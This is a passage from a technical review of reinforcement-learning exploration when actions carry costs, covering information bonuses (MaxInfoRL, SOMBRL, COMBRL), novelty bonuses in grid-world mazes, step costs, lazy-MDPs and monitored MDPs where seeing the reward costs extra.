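Disagreement and Curiosity explore without using the reward, so the action cost does not affect which actions they try. A second policy then trains on their data to maximize the actual reward, much as in GEP-PG on Mountain Car. Sukhija and colleagues tuned the length of the exploration phase by hand and credit this tuning for the good results. MaxInfoRL needed no such tuning, and on the pendulum it had effectively solved the swing-up within 10,000 steps.

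SACEIPO failed because its bonus weight quickly fell to zero. The method trains a second policy on the designer's reward alone and requires the exploring policy to earn at least as much of that reward. When the exploring policy falls short, SACEIPO gives the reward more weight and the bonus less. This rule probably works especially badly with an action cost. Early in training, the second policy can avoid the action cost by staying still, while the exploring policy loses reward with every movement and has not yet found the goal. The exploring policy therefore earns less, and the rule removes the bonus that might have led it to a success.

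Another variant of MaxInfoRL alternates between a policy that follows only the reward and one that follows only the bonus. It did better than SAC under action costs and often matched the main version. But the designer has to set how often it explores. On the pendulum, keeping the same policy for at least 32 steps worked better than allowing a switch at every step. This agrees with the Mountain Car results, where a push had to last to be useful.

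In a test without action costs, a simulated humanoid learned to walk from camera images using the information bonus and no random noise. The same base algorithm struggled without the bonus or the noise. This is encouraging for tasks with action costs, because an agent that explores without random noise avoids the penalties for the extra movement that noise causes.

### Uncertainty as part of the planned reward

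SOMBRL, which Sukhija and colleagues introduced in November 2025, brings the bonus to agents that plan with a learned model. The planner uses only the model's average prediction μ and adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the reward at each step:

r(s, a) + λ · ‖σ(s, a)‖

With λ = 0 the agent is greedy, and with a very large λ it ignores the task and only explores.

Although the planner never imagines a favourable outcome, the sum can still be an optimistic estimate. Let J(μ, π) be the return that the average model predicts for policy π, and U(π) the total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for a large enough λ, the prediction is wrong by at most λ · U(π):

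|J(f, π) − J(μ, π)| ≤ λ · U(π)

The proof compares the model with the real system one step at a time. If the model is calibrated, the error in its predicted next state is at most a multiple of σ(s, a). Both the predicted and the real next state include random noise, so when the error is small, their distributions largely overlap and the expected return from the next state changes only slightly. Adding these changes over all the steps gives the bound.

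Since the agent picks the policy πₜ with the highest sum, it follows that

J(f, π*) ≤ J(μ, π*) + λ · U(π*) ≤ J(μ, πₜ) + λ · U(πₜ)

The planned value is therefore at least as high as the best achievable return, and the rest of the argument is the same as for H-UCRL.

With T episodes of N steps, the regret satisfies

R_T ≤ O( N³ · Γ_T^(3/2) · √T )

where Γ_T is the most information that the data could provide about the dynamics. For 400 steps, N³ is 64 million, compared with the factor of about 10¹²⁰ in the earlier example for H-UCRL. The result assumes Gaussian noise. For other noise, Sukhija and colleagues prove the same growth in T, but the required λ then contains a constant raised to the power N − 1.

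The bound also depends on how smooth the dynamics are. For the smoothest common type of Gaussian process, Γ_T grows only as a power of log T, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. For the Matérn family, whose smoothness parameter is ν, the stated growth rate of Γ_T makes the bound grow more slowly than T only if ν is larger than the number of inputs. A pendulum has four inputs (three state components and the torque), so with the common choices of 1.5 and 2.5 for ν, the bound doesn't guarantee that the average loss goes to zero.

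The λ in the proof is much larger than the one in the experiments. The formula is

λ = C · N · (1 + √d) · β / σ_noise

where d is the number of state components, β is the width of the confidence interval, and C is the larger of the maximum reward and the maximum uncertainty. With C = 1, 200 steps, four components, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, λ would be 12,000. Sukhija and colleagues used 10 in their Gaussian-process experiments and smaller starting values elsewhere. The tests therefore support the bonus as a practical method, but the optimism guarantee doesn't cover them.

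### Camera images and a toy car

Dreamer is a widely used algorithm that learns a model from camera images and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. With the penalty K · ‖a‖, it failed to balance a cart-pole or spin an object with a robot finger. Adding SOMBRL's bonus led to much higher returns on both tasks. Without the bonus, Dreamer also failed under action costs when it received joint positions and speeds instead of images, so the difficulty of learning from images was not the main cause.

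Without action costs, the bonus made little difference on most of the tasks. It helped on the finger task and on the Atari game Venture, where rewards are rare and Dreamer never scored without the bonus. Curi and colleagues found a similar pattern on the pendulum, where greedy planning did as well as optimism until the action penalty rose.

The researchers also taught a fast radio-controlled car to drift into a parking space, which it learned in 20 real trials. Without the bonus, the same algorithm succeeded in only one of five attempts, and in the other four it learned to stay at the starting position. The bonus weight began at 0.5 and fell steadily to zero by the tenth trial, leaving only the task's own reward.

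In simulation, the two versions did about equally well when the car earned reward even far from the parking space. The greedy version got worse as the researchers shrank the rewarded area around the space. The experiment shows that a bonus can prevent standing still on real hardware, but because the researchers didn't vary the penalty for driving, it doesn't measure how large a penalty the bonus can overcome.

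### Scaling the bonus

*Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (Iten, Treven and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems that change continuously instead of in fixed steps. Its algorithm, COMBRL, has a similar regret bound, but the agent has to measure the system more and more often as training goes on. On Mountain Car with its usual energy penalty, one of the test tasks, COMBRL ended with higher returns than greedy planning with the average model.

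Their tuned weights show how hard it is to choose λ by hand. The best value was 50 for a version of Mountain Car, almost 300 times as large as the 0.17 that worked best for a robot arm reaching for a target. The units probably explain part of the difference. The bonus depends on errors in the predicted motion, and the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so even a large relative error produces a small bonus.

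If the weight λ is too small, the action cost still dominates, and if it is too large, the agent keeps looking for unfamiliar states instead of doing the task. In COMBRL's tests, large weights lowered returns on the training task but improved the model's performance on tasks the agent had not trained for. The automatic rule from MaxInfoRL usually lowered the weight during training. With the same rule, SOMBRL's version of Dreamer still learned more slowly than plain Dreamer on two tasks, a harder reaching task and one in which a finger turns an object. Sukhija and colleagues attribute this to an unnecessarily large weight.

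In another test, Iten and colleagues penalized the agent for each interaction with the system and let it choose how long to hold each action. The agent could then reduce its penalty by holding actions for longer, without standing still or giving up the task. In this setting, COMBRL matched or exceeded the returns of its fixed-rate version while interacting less often.

The bonus also takes computing time, mainly to train the extra networks. These are the training times for 100,000 steps:

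| Base algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, PyTorch version | 17.0 min | 39 min | 130% |
| SAC, JAX version | 5.6 min | 7.3 min | 30% |
| MBPO | 9.6 min | 13.7 min | 43% |
| Dreamer | 42.2 min | 46.3 min | 10% |

The relative increase in running time is smallest for Dreamer, which already spends most of its time training a large model. The bonus saves time compared with H-UCRL, which took 90 minutes on the pendulum with Gaussian processes, while SOMBRL took 30.

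### Paying for actions that rarely work

An information bonus applies to any unfamiliar transition. Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, reward particular actions instead. In many environments, moving almost always changes something, while picking up an object or opening a door works only in a few places. Their method, DoWhaM, counts how often the agent has used each action, U(a), and how often the action changed the state, E(a). The bonus is

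B(a) = (η^(1 − E(a)/U(a)) − 1) / (η − 1)

and the agent receives it only when the action has an effect. The method also divides the bonus by the square root of the number of visits to the resulting state in the current episode, so that the agent can't collect it by repeating one trick.

With η = 40, for example, the bonus is 0.93 for an action that works 2 per cent of the time, 0.14 for one that works 50 per cent of the time and 0.005 for one that works 95 per cent of the time. As the agent learns where a rare action works, fewer of its attempts fail, so E/U rises and the bonus falls.

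Seurin and colleagues tested DoWhaM in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys, boxes and locked doors, where the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal. DoWhaM needed between a half and a tenth as much experience as other methods. These tasks did not penalise individual actions, but the formula shows how large the bonus would have to be if they did. An action that works 2 per cent of the time brings an average bonus of 0.02 × 0.93, or about 0.019, per random attempt. To offset a penalty of c per attempt, the designer would have to multiply the bonus by about 54 · c. Once the agent knows where the action works, a multiplier only slightly larger than c is enough at first. The bonus is therefore better at making an agent repeat a rare success than at offsetting the penalties for the failures before it.

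### When the bonus rewards the wrong experience

A bonus large enough to overcome the action cost can still lead the agent to gather the wrong data. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) say that one policy explores strictly better than another if the first policy's record is enough to simulate what the second would have observed, but not the other way round.

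Their main example is a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a moment the agent can't predict, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping a display on. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the display. The display shows random digits and colours that follow a known rule. The agent can observe the alarm either way, so inspecting is strictly better exploration.

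Several standard bonuses still favour the display. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours it over any period of at least 64 steps, because the display keeps producing varied symbols. A bonus for surprising observations favours it at every discount factor below 1, because random symbols never become predictable. Empowerment, which rewards the agent's ability to influence its future observations, favours it because the agent's buttons affect the digits.

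An agent rewarded for information gain inspects at every discount factor below 1. Without discounting, over unlimited time, the reward no longer favors inspecting, because an agent that skips the inspection learns the same amount on average by waiting. Each policy then collects two bits in total.

Even a bonus for changes in belief can reward the wrong action if it measures those changes by something other than information gain. Suppose the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875. Learning three in sequence earns 1 each time, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses to learn less. With information gain as the bonus, learning all four earns 4 bits and learning three earns 3, so the agent chooses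 to learn all four.

Viteri and colleagues also prove that when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a positive probability, maximising total information gain never selects a policy that another strictly beats. This favours the kind of bonus that MaxInfoRL uses over prediction error or novelty. But the proof assumes the agent computes information gain exactly and maximises it perfectly, while MaxInfoRL estimates an upper bound from a few networks. The analysis also leaves out task rewards and action costs, so it can't be used to work out how large the bonus must be. The Curiosity baseline, which uses prediction error, still did fairly well under action costs on the pendulum, cart-pole and walker. Those simulators have almost no randomness, so nearly every surprise comes from something the agent can learn.

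## Grid worlds: when a charge stops learning and when it helps

The same kind of charge can stop learning in one small maze and do no harm in another. A charge on every step can even speed up the search for a goal. Whether a charge helps or harms depends largely on what the agent can do to avoid it. This is easiest to see in grid worlds, where researchers can change only the charge.

### A maze where learning stops

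Malegaonkar and colleagues use the name MysteryPath for the invisible-path maze from the first section. Every episode has a new path, so the agent must find it by trial and error within 128 steps and remember which steps were safe. A step off the path, or fall, sends the agent back to the start and, in the charged version, adds a penalty of 1/128.

The researchers trained six neural networks on this task with PPO, for 20 million steps with ten random seeds each. Five have a memory, and the sixth, a control, reacts only to its current observation. E3B and NovelD are exploration bonuses. These are the shares of evaluation episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

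| Network | No charge, no bonus | Charge, no bonus | Charge with E3B | Charge with NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The researchers argue that the charge leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. This is true for an agent that knows the path, but no agent knows it at the start of an episode, so even the best one incurs the charge for some falls. The total is small. With the E3B bonus, GatedDeltaNet fell about seven times per episode, for a total charge of 0.055, and reached the goal in 58 per cent of episodes. Searching for the path therefore earns roughly ten times the charge it incurs, whereas an agent that avoids falls altogether earns nothing.

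Without a bonus, the agents' median number of falls per episode was zero over the last 80 per cent of training, and episodes ran to the full 128 steps. The learning signal probably changed from deceptive to flat. Early in training, the failed episodes with the fewest falls had the highest returns, which taught the agents to avoid untested steps. Once they stopped falling, every return was zero. The critic, the network that predicts returns, then made almost no errors, so PPO had no differences in return to learn from.

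A reward for harmless behaviour can have nearly the same effect as a penalty on exploring. In another version of the maze, falls carried no penalty, but the agent earned about 0.0008 each time it stepped onto a square it had already visited. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, the five networks with memory still succeeded in only 2 to 7 per cent of episodes.

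### Why a random policy can still be stuck

The policies that had stopped falling were still highly random. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices in each position, not how many positions it reaches. So although high entropy usually indicates that an agent is still exploring, a highly random policy may reach few positions.

Suppose three of the four moves are known to be free, and the fourth is an untested step that may lead along the path or off it. An agent that chooses evenly among all four has the maximum entropy, log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One that chooses evenly among the three free moves has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, or 79 per cent of the maximum, although it never takes the only step it could learn from. PPO's entropy bonus slightly favours the fourth move, but it gives the agent no reason to take a whole series of untested steps.

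In Mountain Car, the energy penalty applies to the noise itself, so a policy that can adjust its noise becomes less random. In MysteryPath, the agent can act randomly without penalty as long as it keeps to safe moves. A designer who uses entropy to check whether exploration has stopped could therefore notice the problem in Mountain Car but miss it in MysteryPath.

### Two bonuses for reaching new places

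E3B and NovelD both reward the agent for reaching new places, whereas the information-gain bonuses in the previous section reward it for improving its model. E3B comes from Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*. A neural network describes each observation as a list of numbers φ(s), and the bonus is

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

where the matrix C summarises the observations made so far in the episode. The bonus is large when the current observation differs from the earlier ones. If φ simply records which square the agent is on, the formula reduces to 1/N, where N is the number of visits to that square in the current episode.

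With this simple form, an agent that moves back and forth between two squares for 120 steps earns a total bonus of about 9.4. One that visits 20 squares six times each earns 49. The bonus therefore distinguishes a real search from random movement in a small area, which entropy cannot do.

NovelD, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, rewards the agent for moving from a familiar place to an unfamiliar one:

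b(s, s′) = max(w(s′) − α · w(s), 0)

The agent receives this bonus only on its first visit to s′ in an episode. Here α is a constant and w measures novelty over all of training. To compute w, the method trains one network to imitate another that has fixed random weights. The imitation is poor for observations the agent has rarely seen, so a large error indicates novelty.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea without any task reward in four corridors that share an entrance and have lengths of 40, 10, 30 and 10. With an ordinary count-based bonus, the agent made about 66,000 visits to the longest corridor and 8,000 to one of the short ones. With a count-based version of NovelD, it spread its visits almost evenly, making 25,000 to 29,000 in each corridor.

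Both bonuses reset at least partly in each episode. Henaff and colleagues removed the per-episode term from NovelD and two similar methods on a grid-world task, and all three failed to learn. In MysteryPath, the squares soon become familiar during training, but the agent still has to search them for a new path in every episode.

### How the bonuses overcame the charge

With either bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did about as well with the charge as without it. Over training, E3B's bonus averaged 0.0203 per step, or 2.6 times the charge for a fall, while NovelD's averaged 0.0023, or 0.3 times the charge. Since both worked about equally well, Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps by breaking the stagnation and doesn't need to be larger than the charge.

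This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The bonus is averaged over every step, but the charge applies only when the agent falls. Over a full 128-step episode, NovelD's bonus of 0.0023 per step adds up to about 0.29, while the charges for GatedDeltaNet's six or seven falls total about 0.05. NovelD also gives its bonus only on first visits, so a single bonus can be far larger than the average. The smaller bonus may therefore still outweigh the charge when the agent decides whether to take an untested step.

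The researchers also report that agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no success to learn from. In the 12 runs with a bonus for which they list a first success, the agent reached the goal within 10,000 steps. The listed settings imply that PPO updates the policy every 8,192 steps, and 11 of these successes came before the first update. If the counts are correct, the bonus could not yet have changed the policy, so an untrained agent can sometimes reach the goal by luck. The bonus may then matter mostly because it keeps the agent searching after the first few updates. But an agent without a bonus should occasionally have the same early luck, which is hard to reconcile with the report that it never succeeded.

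The E3B bonus can also lower success rates. When the researchers made it about three times as large in the version without a charge, the two networks that had benefited most from it had a success rate of zero after 5 million steps, though they tried this only once per network. When the agent instead earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, E3B lowered the average success of the networks with memory from 49 to 39 per cent. In the version without a charge, it also lowered the success of the network without memory from 6 per cent to almost zero, since finding safe steps is of little use to an agent that can't remember them.

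The bonuses also depend on a suitable description of the agent's surroundings. Henaff and colleagues found that the original NovelD failed in a set of dungeon games because the screen included a step counter, which made every observation new even if the agent stayed where it was. E3B reduces this problem by training its description to predict which action the agent took between two observations, so the description tends to leave out details the agent can't influence.

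### A second maze, where the charge did no harm

Malegaonkar and colleagues ran a matching test in MemoryS13, a maze with an object near the start that serves as a cue. The agent sees only a three-by-three area, so it has to go and look for the cue, then walk down a corridor to a junction and choose the matching object from two. A correct choice gives a reward of 1, and an agent that chooses without having seen the cue is right half the time. An episode lasts at most 845 steps, and in the charged version each move subtracts 1/845 from the reward.

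This charge did not stop the agents from learning. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet succeeded in about 50 per cent of episodes whether or not moves were charged, which means they were guessing. The charge lowered GatedDeltaNet's average success rate from 76 to 68 per cent and Mamba-2's from 86 to 79 per cent, but both drops are small compared with the variation between runs. With an E3B or NovelD bonus, all five networks with memory succeeded in 84 to 98 per cent of episodes under the charge.

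The researchers explain the difference by the lack of a free state in which the agent can settle. This contradicts their own description of the maze, in which one of the seven actions, "done", carries no charge. An agent could choose "done" at every step and incur no charge, so a do-nothing policy was available in this maze too.

The reward for guessing is a more likely explanation. An agent that reaches the junction and picks an object at random earns 0.5 on average. At 1/845 per move, it still earns more than by doing nothing if it makes fewer than about 422 charged moves on the way. So the agent has a good chance of finding out early that moving is better than doing nothing, before it has learned what the cue is for. In MysteryPath, by contrast, an agent that gets only part of the way along the path earns nothing.

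Giving a reward of −1 for a wrong choice would test this explanation. A blind guess would then earn zero on average, so an agent that always chose "done" would do better than one that was charged for walking to the junction and then guessed. If the agents stopped moving under this change, the expected reward from guessing must have kept them moving in the original test.

The charge may even have helped the network without memory, which can't use the cue and so can only guess. Without the charge, three of its ten runs ended with a success rate of zero, lowering its average to 35 per cent. With the charge, it averaged 50 per cent, with little variation between runs. Six of the seven actions carry the same charge, so it works much like a uniform step cost, which rewards the agent for finishing sooner.

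### When every step costs the same

A uniform step cost, as the first section explained, makes untried actions look better than tried ones if every estimate starts at zero. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, describe how this works in Q-learning without random actions. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, pays 1 and replaces the estimate with

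Q(s, a) ← −1 + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Three squares lie in a row, with a goal to the right of the third. The agent starts on square 1, γ is 1, and the agent goes left whenever two estimates are equal. It first bumps into the wall, and the estimate for "left" drops to −1. "Right" is still at 0, so the agent moves to square 2. There it goes left again, and the estimate for that move drops to −2, because it led to a square where both estimates are already −1. When the agent returns to square 2, "right" is the only action still at 0, so it continues to square 3. It reaches the goal after nine moves in total, even though it went left at every tie.

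Koenig and Simmons show that, in a maze with n states and fixed consequences for each action, this search needs at most a number of steps proportional to n³ to reach a goal. They also show that no method that starts without knowing what its actions do can have a worst case that grows more slowly across all such mazes. A method that remembers a map can still be faster in particular mazes. In one of their examples, it needs a number of steps proportional to n², while Q-learning can need a number proportional to n³.

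### Working out the action gap

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* compares the two kinds of reward by their action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When value estimates contain errors, a small gap makes it hard to tell which action is better. The test uses a chain of 60 states and a discount factor of 0.95. The agent starts at the left end, 59 moves from the goal.

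With a reward of 1 at the goal, moving right from the start is worth 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. A wasted move at the left end delays the reward by one step, so moving left is worth 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0461, and the action gap is 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step and no reward at the goal, a wasted move adds a 60th penalty. That penalty is 0.95⁵⁹ when discounted to the start, so the action gap is 0.0485, 20 times as large. A reward that combines both has a gap of 0.0509, the sum of the two.

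Q-learning learned faster with the step cost than with the goal reward, as the gaps suggest. However, the gap can't explain how a step cost helps the agent find the goal for the first time. At a distance of d moves from the goal, the step cost gives a state the value

−(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95^(d−1)) = 20 · 0.95^d − 20

The goal reward gives it the value 0.95^d. The two values differ by a factor of 20 and a constant of −20. The factor accounts for the larger gap, but multiplying every reward by 20 would not change the choices of an agent whose estimates all start at zero. The constant does change them because it makes every true value negative except at the goal, so an untried action with an estimate of zero looks as good as having reached the goal.

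The step cost therefore works as a form of optimism. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* finds the same effect for potential-based shaping, which speeds up learning because starting estimates of zero are pessimistic under the original goal reward but optimistic under the shaped one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, warns that a poorly chosen potential can have the opposite effect, because it amounts to starting with low estimates. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that either charging for each action or changing the starting estimates can make goal-directed exploration tractable.

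The 60-state chain is also easy to search. An agent that moves left or right at random needs 59 × 60 = 3,540 moves on average to reach the goal for the first time. The search takes exponentially long only if a wrong move undoes many right ones, as a fall does in MysteryPath.

### Where a step cost does not help

Moving at random can be a faster way to find a goal. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) ran Q-learning on grids in which every move costs the same. In grids with many obstacles and few open squares, agents that mostly followed their estimates found the goal sooner. In a large open grid with a distant goal, an agent that moved entirely at random found it sooner than one that always followed its estimates. The agent that follows its estimates keeps trying actions it hasn't used, and an open grid has many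 of these.

Finding a good route differs from finding the goal for the first time. On one of the grids with obstacles, the agent that always followed its estimates learned the correct cost of the journey from the start in 0.17 seconds of computing time, while the random agent took 1.28 seconds. But the agent that followed its estimates never learned the correct values for the whole grid, because it neglected squares away from its route.

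How much a step cost helps also depends on the learning method. The optimism it creates is hard to maintain in a neural network, and PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing stored value estimates. If every step in MysteryPath carried a penalty of 1/128, all failed episodes would have the same undiscounted return of −1. The penalty would no longer favour agents that avoid falls, but it also wouldn't lead them to the goal before the first success.

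### Charging the agent for taking control

In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) penalize an agent for making its own decisions. They add a "lazy" action that carries no penalty and hands the next move to a default policy, which in most of their experiments moves at random. Every other action carries a penalty of η. The best policy takes control only where its best action exceeds the default policy's average choice in value by more than η. In the game Breakout, for example, the trained agent took control shortly before the ball reached the paddle and otherwise let the default policy move the paddle.

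This charge falls on deliberate actions and leaves one option free, which is to move at random. An agent that avoids the charge can therefore still come across something new, even though the charge otherwise resembles the kind that stops learning.

The researchers tested the effect on exploration in a grid where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. They placed an apple worth 0.1 in the first room, and eating it ends the episode. Ordinary Q-learning settled for the apple. With η = 0.03, the agent learned to reach the treasure, but with η = 0.05 it never took control. These results are averages over 100 runs.

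The smaller charge probably helped by discouraging the agent from walking to the apple from a distance. Four deliberate steps at 0.03 each add up to a charge of 0.12, which is more than the apple's reward. The agent keeps wandering instead, and its random moves sometimes lead it to the key. The charge thus removes a local optimum in the original reward.

The agent may have failed at a charge of 0.05 because the cost hid a useful action. Jacq and colleagues also computed the best policy for the same task without the apple, and at 0.05 that policy still took control at the doorways and near the treasure. Taking control was therefore probably still worthwhile with the apple, but the agent didn't learn this. The useful range of charges in this task is narrow, since the agent solved it at 0.03 but became passive at 0.05.

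The comparison also changes two things at once, because the agent without a charge had no lazy action either. Part of the benefit may come from being able to choose random movement, regardless of the charge. A test with the lazy action available and η set to zero would separate the two effects.

The results on Atari games are weaker. The researchers tried six games that are hard to explore, with charges from 0.005 to 0.2 and three runs per setting, and compared the scores with those of a standard DQN agent. Low charges doubled the score in Frostbite. In Private Eye, an agent that took control 20 per cent of the time slightly exceeded the standard score. In most of the other games the charge lowered the score somewhat, but often not by much given how rarely the agent took control. In Zaxxon, for example, the agent reached 80 per cent of the standard score while making fewer than 30 per cent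 of the decisions itself.

### What the free behaviour leads to

A charge changes which behaviour looks best before the agent has found the reward. In MysteryPath, an agent that avoids the charge stays on safe squares and learns nothing about the path. Under a uniform step cost, the agent can avoid further charges only by reaching the goal. In a lazy-MDP, the agent avoids the charge by following the default policy, which still explores, at least when it moves at random. If the default policy stood still, the agent would probably learn nothing, as in MysteryPath.

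A free way to rest is dangerous only if early attempts at the task earn less than resting does. In MemoryS13, even guessing earned 0.5, so resting was not attractive. A designer can check this before training by running an untrained agent for a few thousand episodes and comparing its average return, including charges, with the return of the best free behaviour. If resting earns more, the agent will need some other reason to explore.

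The designer can also change what the charge applies to. In MysteryPath, an agent learns that a place is off the path the first time it falls there, so falling there again in the same episode teaches it nothing. Charging only for repeated falls would still discourage careless behaviour, but would let the agent test each new step without a penalty.

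## Paying to see the reward: a case where optimism fails

Some penalized actions only show the agent how well it is doing. In a clinical trial, for example, the reward may be the patient's recovery, which takes an expensive test to measure. The test doesn't make the patient healthier, so a program can stop ordering it once it has learned which treatment works, but it can't learn that without the test. Optimism overcame the action cost in Deep Sea and on the pendulum, but here it gives the agent no reason to order the test.

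### Monitored decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses an extension called a monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP). It adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its task reward.

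The monitor has its own states (a camera that is on or off), its own actions (asking an expert) and its own rewards, which are usually charges. At each step the agent chooses an action for the environment and one for the monitor. It always sees the monitor's reward M, but in place of the task reward R it may get only the symbol ⊥, which means that no value is available. Its goal is still to maximise the sum of both:

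E[ Σₜ γᵗ · (Rₜ + Mₜ) ]

Hidden rewards count in full. A plant benefits from water whether or not anyone is there to tell the robot so.

### Why an optimistic agent never presses the button

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has pressed a button, and pressing the button carries a penalty.

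Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and lies one move away, while the large coin is worth 1 and lies three moves away. The button is at the start, and pressing it costs 0.2. The discount factor is 0.95 per move, and taking a coin ends the episode. An optimistic agent that has seen neither coin assumes both are worth 1.

| Plan | Return the agent expects | Actual return | Agent sees the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
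| Left coin, no button | 0.95 | 0.095 | No |
| Right coin, no button | 0.86 | 0.86 | No |
| Button, then left coin | 0.75 | −0.105 | Yes |
| Button, then right coin | 0.66 | 0.66 | Yes |

The agent takes the left coin without pressing the button. It earns 0.095 but doesn't see the reward, so in the next episode it still expects 0.95 and does the same again. It earns about 0.76 less per episode than it would with the best plan. If it pressed the button once on the way to the left coin, its estimate for that coin would fall from 1 to 0.1, and it would go to the right coin from then on.

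Whatever the coins are worth, pressing the button and taking a coin returns 0.2 less than taking the same coin without pressing. Thompson sampling therefore fails too. An agent that samples possible values for the coins may go left in one episode and right in the next, but it never presses the button, so its beliefs never change.

In Deep Sea, moving right is the best policy if the chest holds treasure, and following that policy reveals whether it does. But pressing the button is not part of the best policy in any possible world. More frequent rewards don't help. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell carries a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

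An information bonus can solve this example. If the agent thinks the left coin is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, seeing its value provides one bit of information, so any bonus above 0.2 per bit makes pressing the button worthwhile. However, Parisi and colleagues say that computing the information gain can be intractable even for small problems.

Optimism can also fail when every reward is visible. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) analyses a problem with one decision per round and three options, which earn 1, 0 and 1 − ε on average. The first and third are so similar that comparing them directly takes many trials. The second earns nothing on average, but choosing it quickly reveals which of the other two is better. In one version with ε = 0.001, the smallest achievable loss over n rounds grows as 8 · log n, but without the second option it grows as 2,000 · log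 n. An optimistic agent soon learns that the second option is poor and largely stops choosing it. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling reaches the best rate on such problems in general. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports much better results on this problem from newer algorithms that weigh an option's estimated shortfall against its uncertainty.

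### How much an observation is worth

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler setting, in which the agent can pay a fixed cost c at any step to see its current reward. With one decision per round, the best strategy is to pay for a number of rounds and then stop for good. If paying isn't worthwhile now, it won't be in the next round either, because the agent will know no more and have less time left to use what it learns.

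Observation costs make comparing similar options much more expensive. To distinguish two options whose average rewards differ by 0.01, an agent needs roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 observations. If the rewards are free to see, choosing the worse option in all of these trials loses 100. At a cost of 2 per observation, the comparison costs 20,000. Using the worse option for a million rounds loses only 10,000, so an agent with a million rounds to play should guess. In the worst case, the total loss over n rounds grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when rewards are free to see.

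An agent that looks only one observation ahead stops paying too early, since a single result rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many observations in a row, m, it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent pays only if

c · m < α · L

where L is the loss it expects if it commits to its current favourite for all the remaining rounds, and α is a constant that the designer sets. This rule never quite beat the best alternative in their tests, but it was more robust to changes in the cost.

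*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) instead treats the problem as planning over what the agent will know later. The planner can then account for the future benefits of an observation, but it must evaluate many more situations.

### Going to the least-visited place

Parisi and colleagues avoid estimating the value of information. Their agent explores by trying everything about equally often, whatever it expects to earn. A "pair" below is a combination of a state and an action, and it includes the state of the monitor, so moving right with the button on and moving right with it off are different pairs. At every step t, the agent does the following:

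1. It finds the pair it has tried least often and makes it the goal. A fixed order breaks ties, so the goal stays the same until the agent reaches it.
2. It computes the ratio β = log t / N, where N is the number of times it has tried the goal pair.
3. If β is above a threshold, set to 0.01 in the experiments, it explores by heading for the goal.
4. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value Q.

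To reach the goal, the agent uses a successor representation, which predicts how often it will visit a given place in the future. For each goal pair g, it learns

S_g(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ · 1(the agent performs g at step k) ]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The agent can learn S_g with ordinary Q-learning, using a reward of 1 for performing g and 0 for anything else. In a corridor, S_g is higher for a step towards g than for a step away from it, because visits that happen sooner are discounted less. The agent picks the action with the highest S_g, with some random actions while the estimates are still poor.

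The agent can always see whether it has performed g, so hidden task rewards don't affect this part of the learning. It also keeps an average of the task rewards it has seen for each state and action of the environment, regardless of the monitor's state, and uses that average to update Q whenever the reward is hidden. Rewards it sees with the button on therefore also correct its estimates for when the button is off. In the corridor, the agent must eventually try every pair in which the button is on, so it presses the button, sees both coins and learns to take the large one without pressing.

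### When the method is sure to work

The proof counts the trips the agent makes to each goal. It sets out for a pair only while β is above the threshold b, so by step t it has started at most about log t / b + 1 trips to that pair. With P pairs and an average of at most D steps per trip, the expected share of time spent exploring is less than

(P · D / t) · (log t / b + 1)

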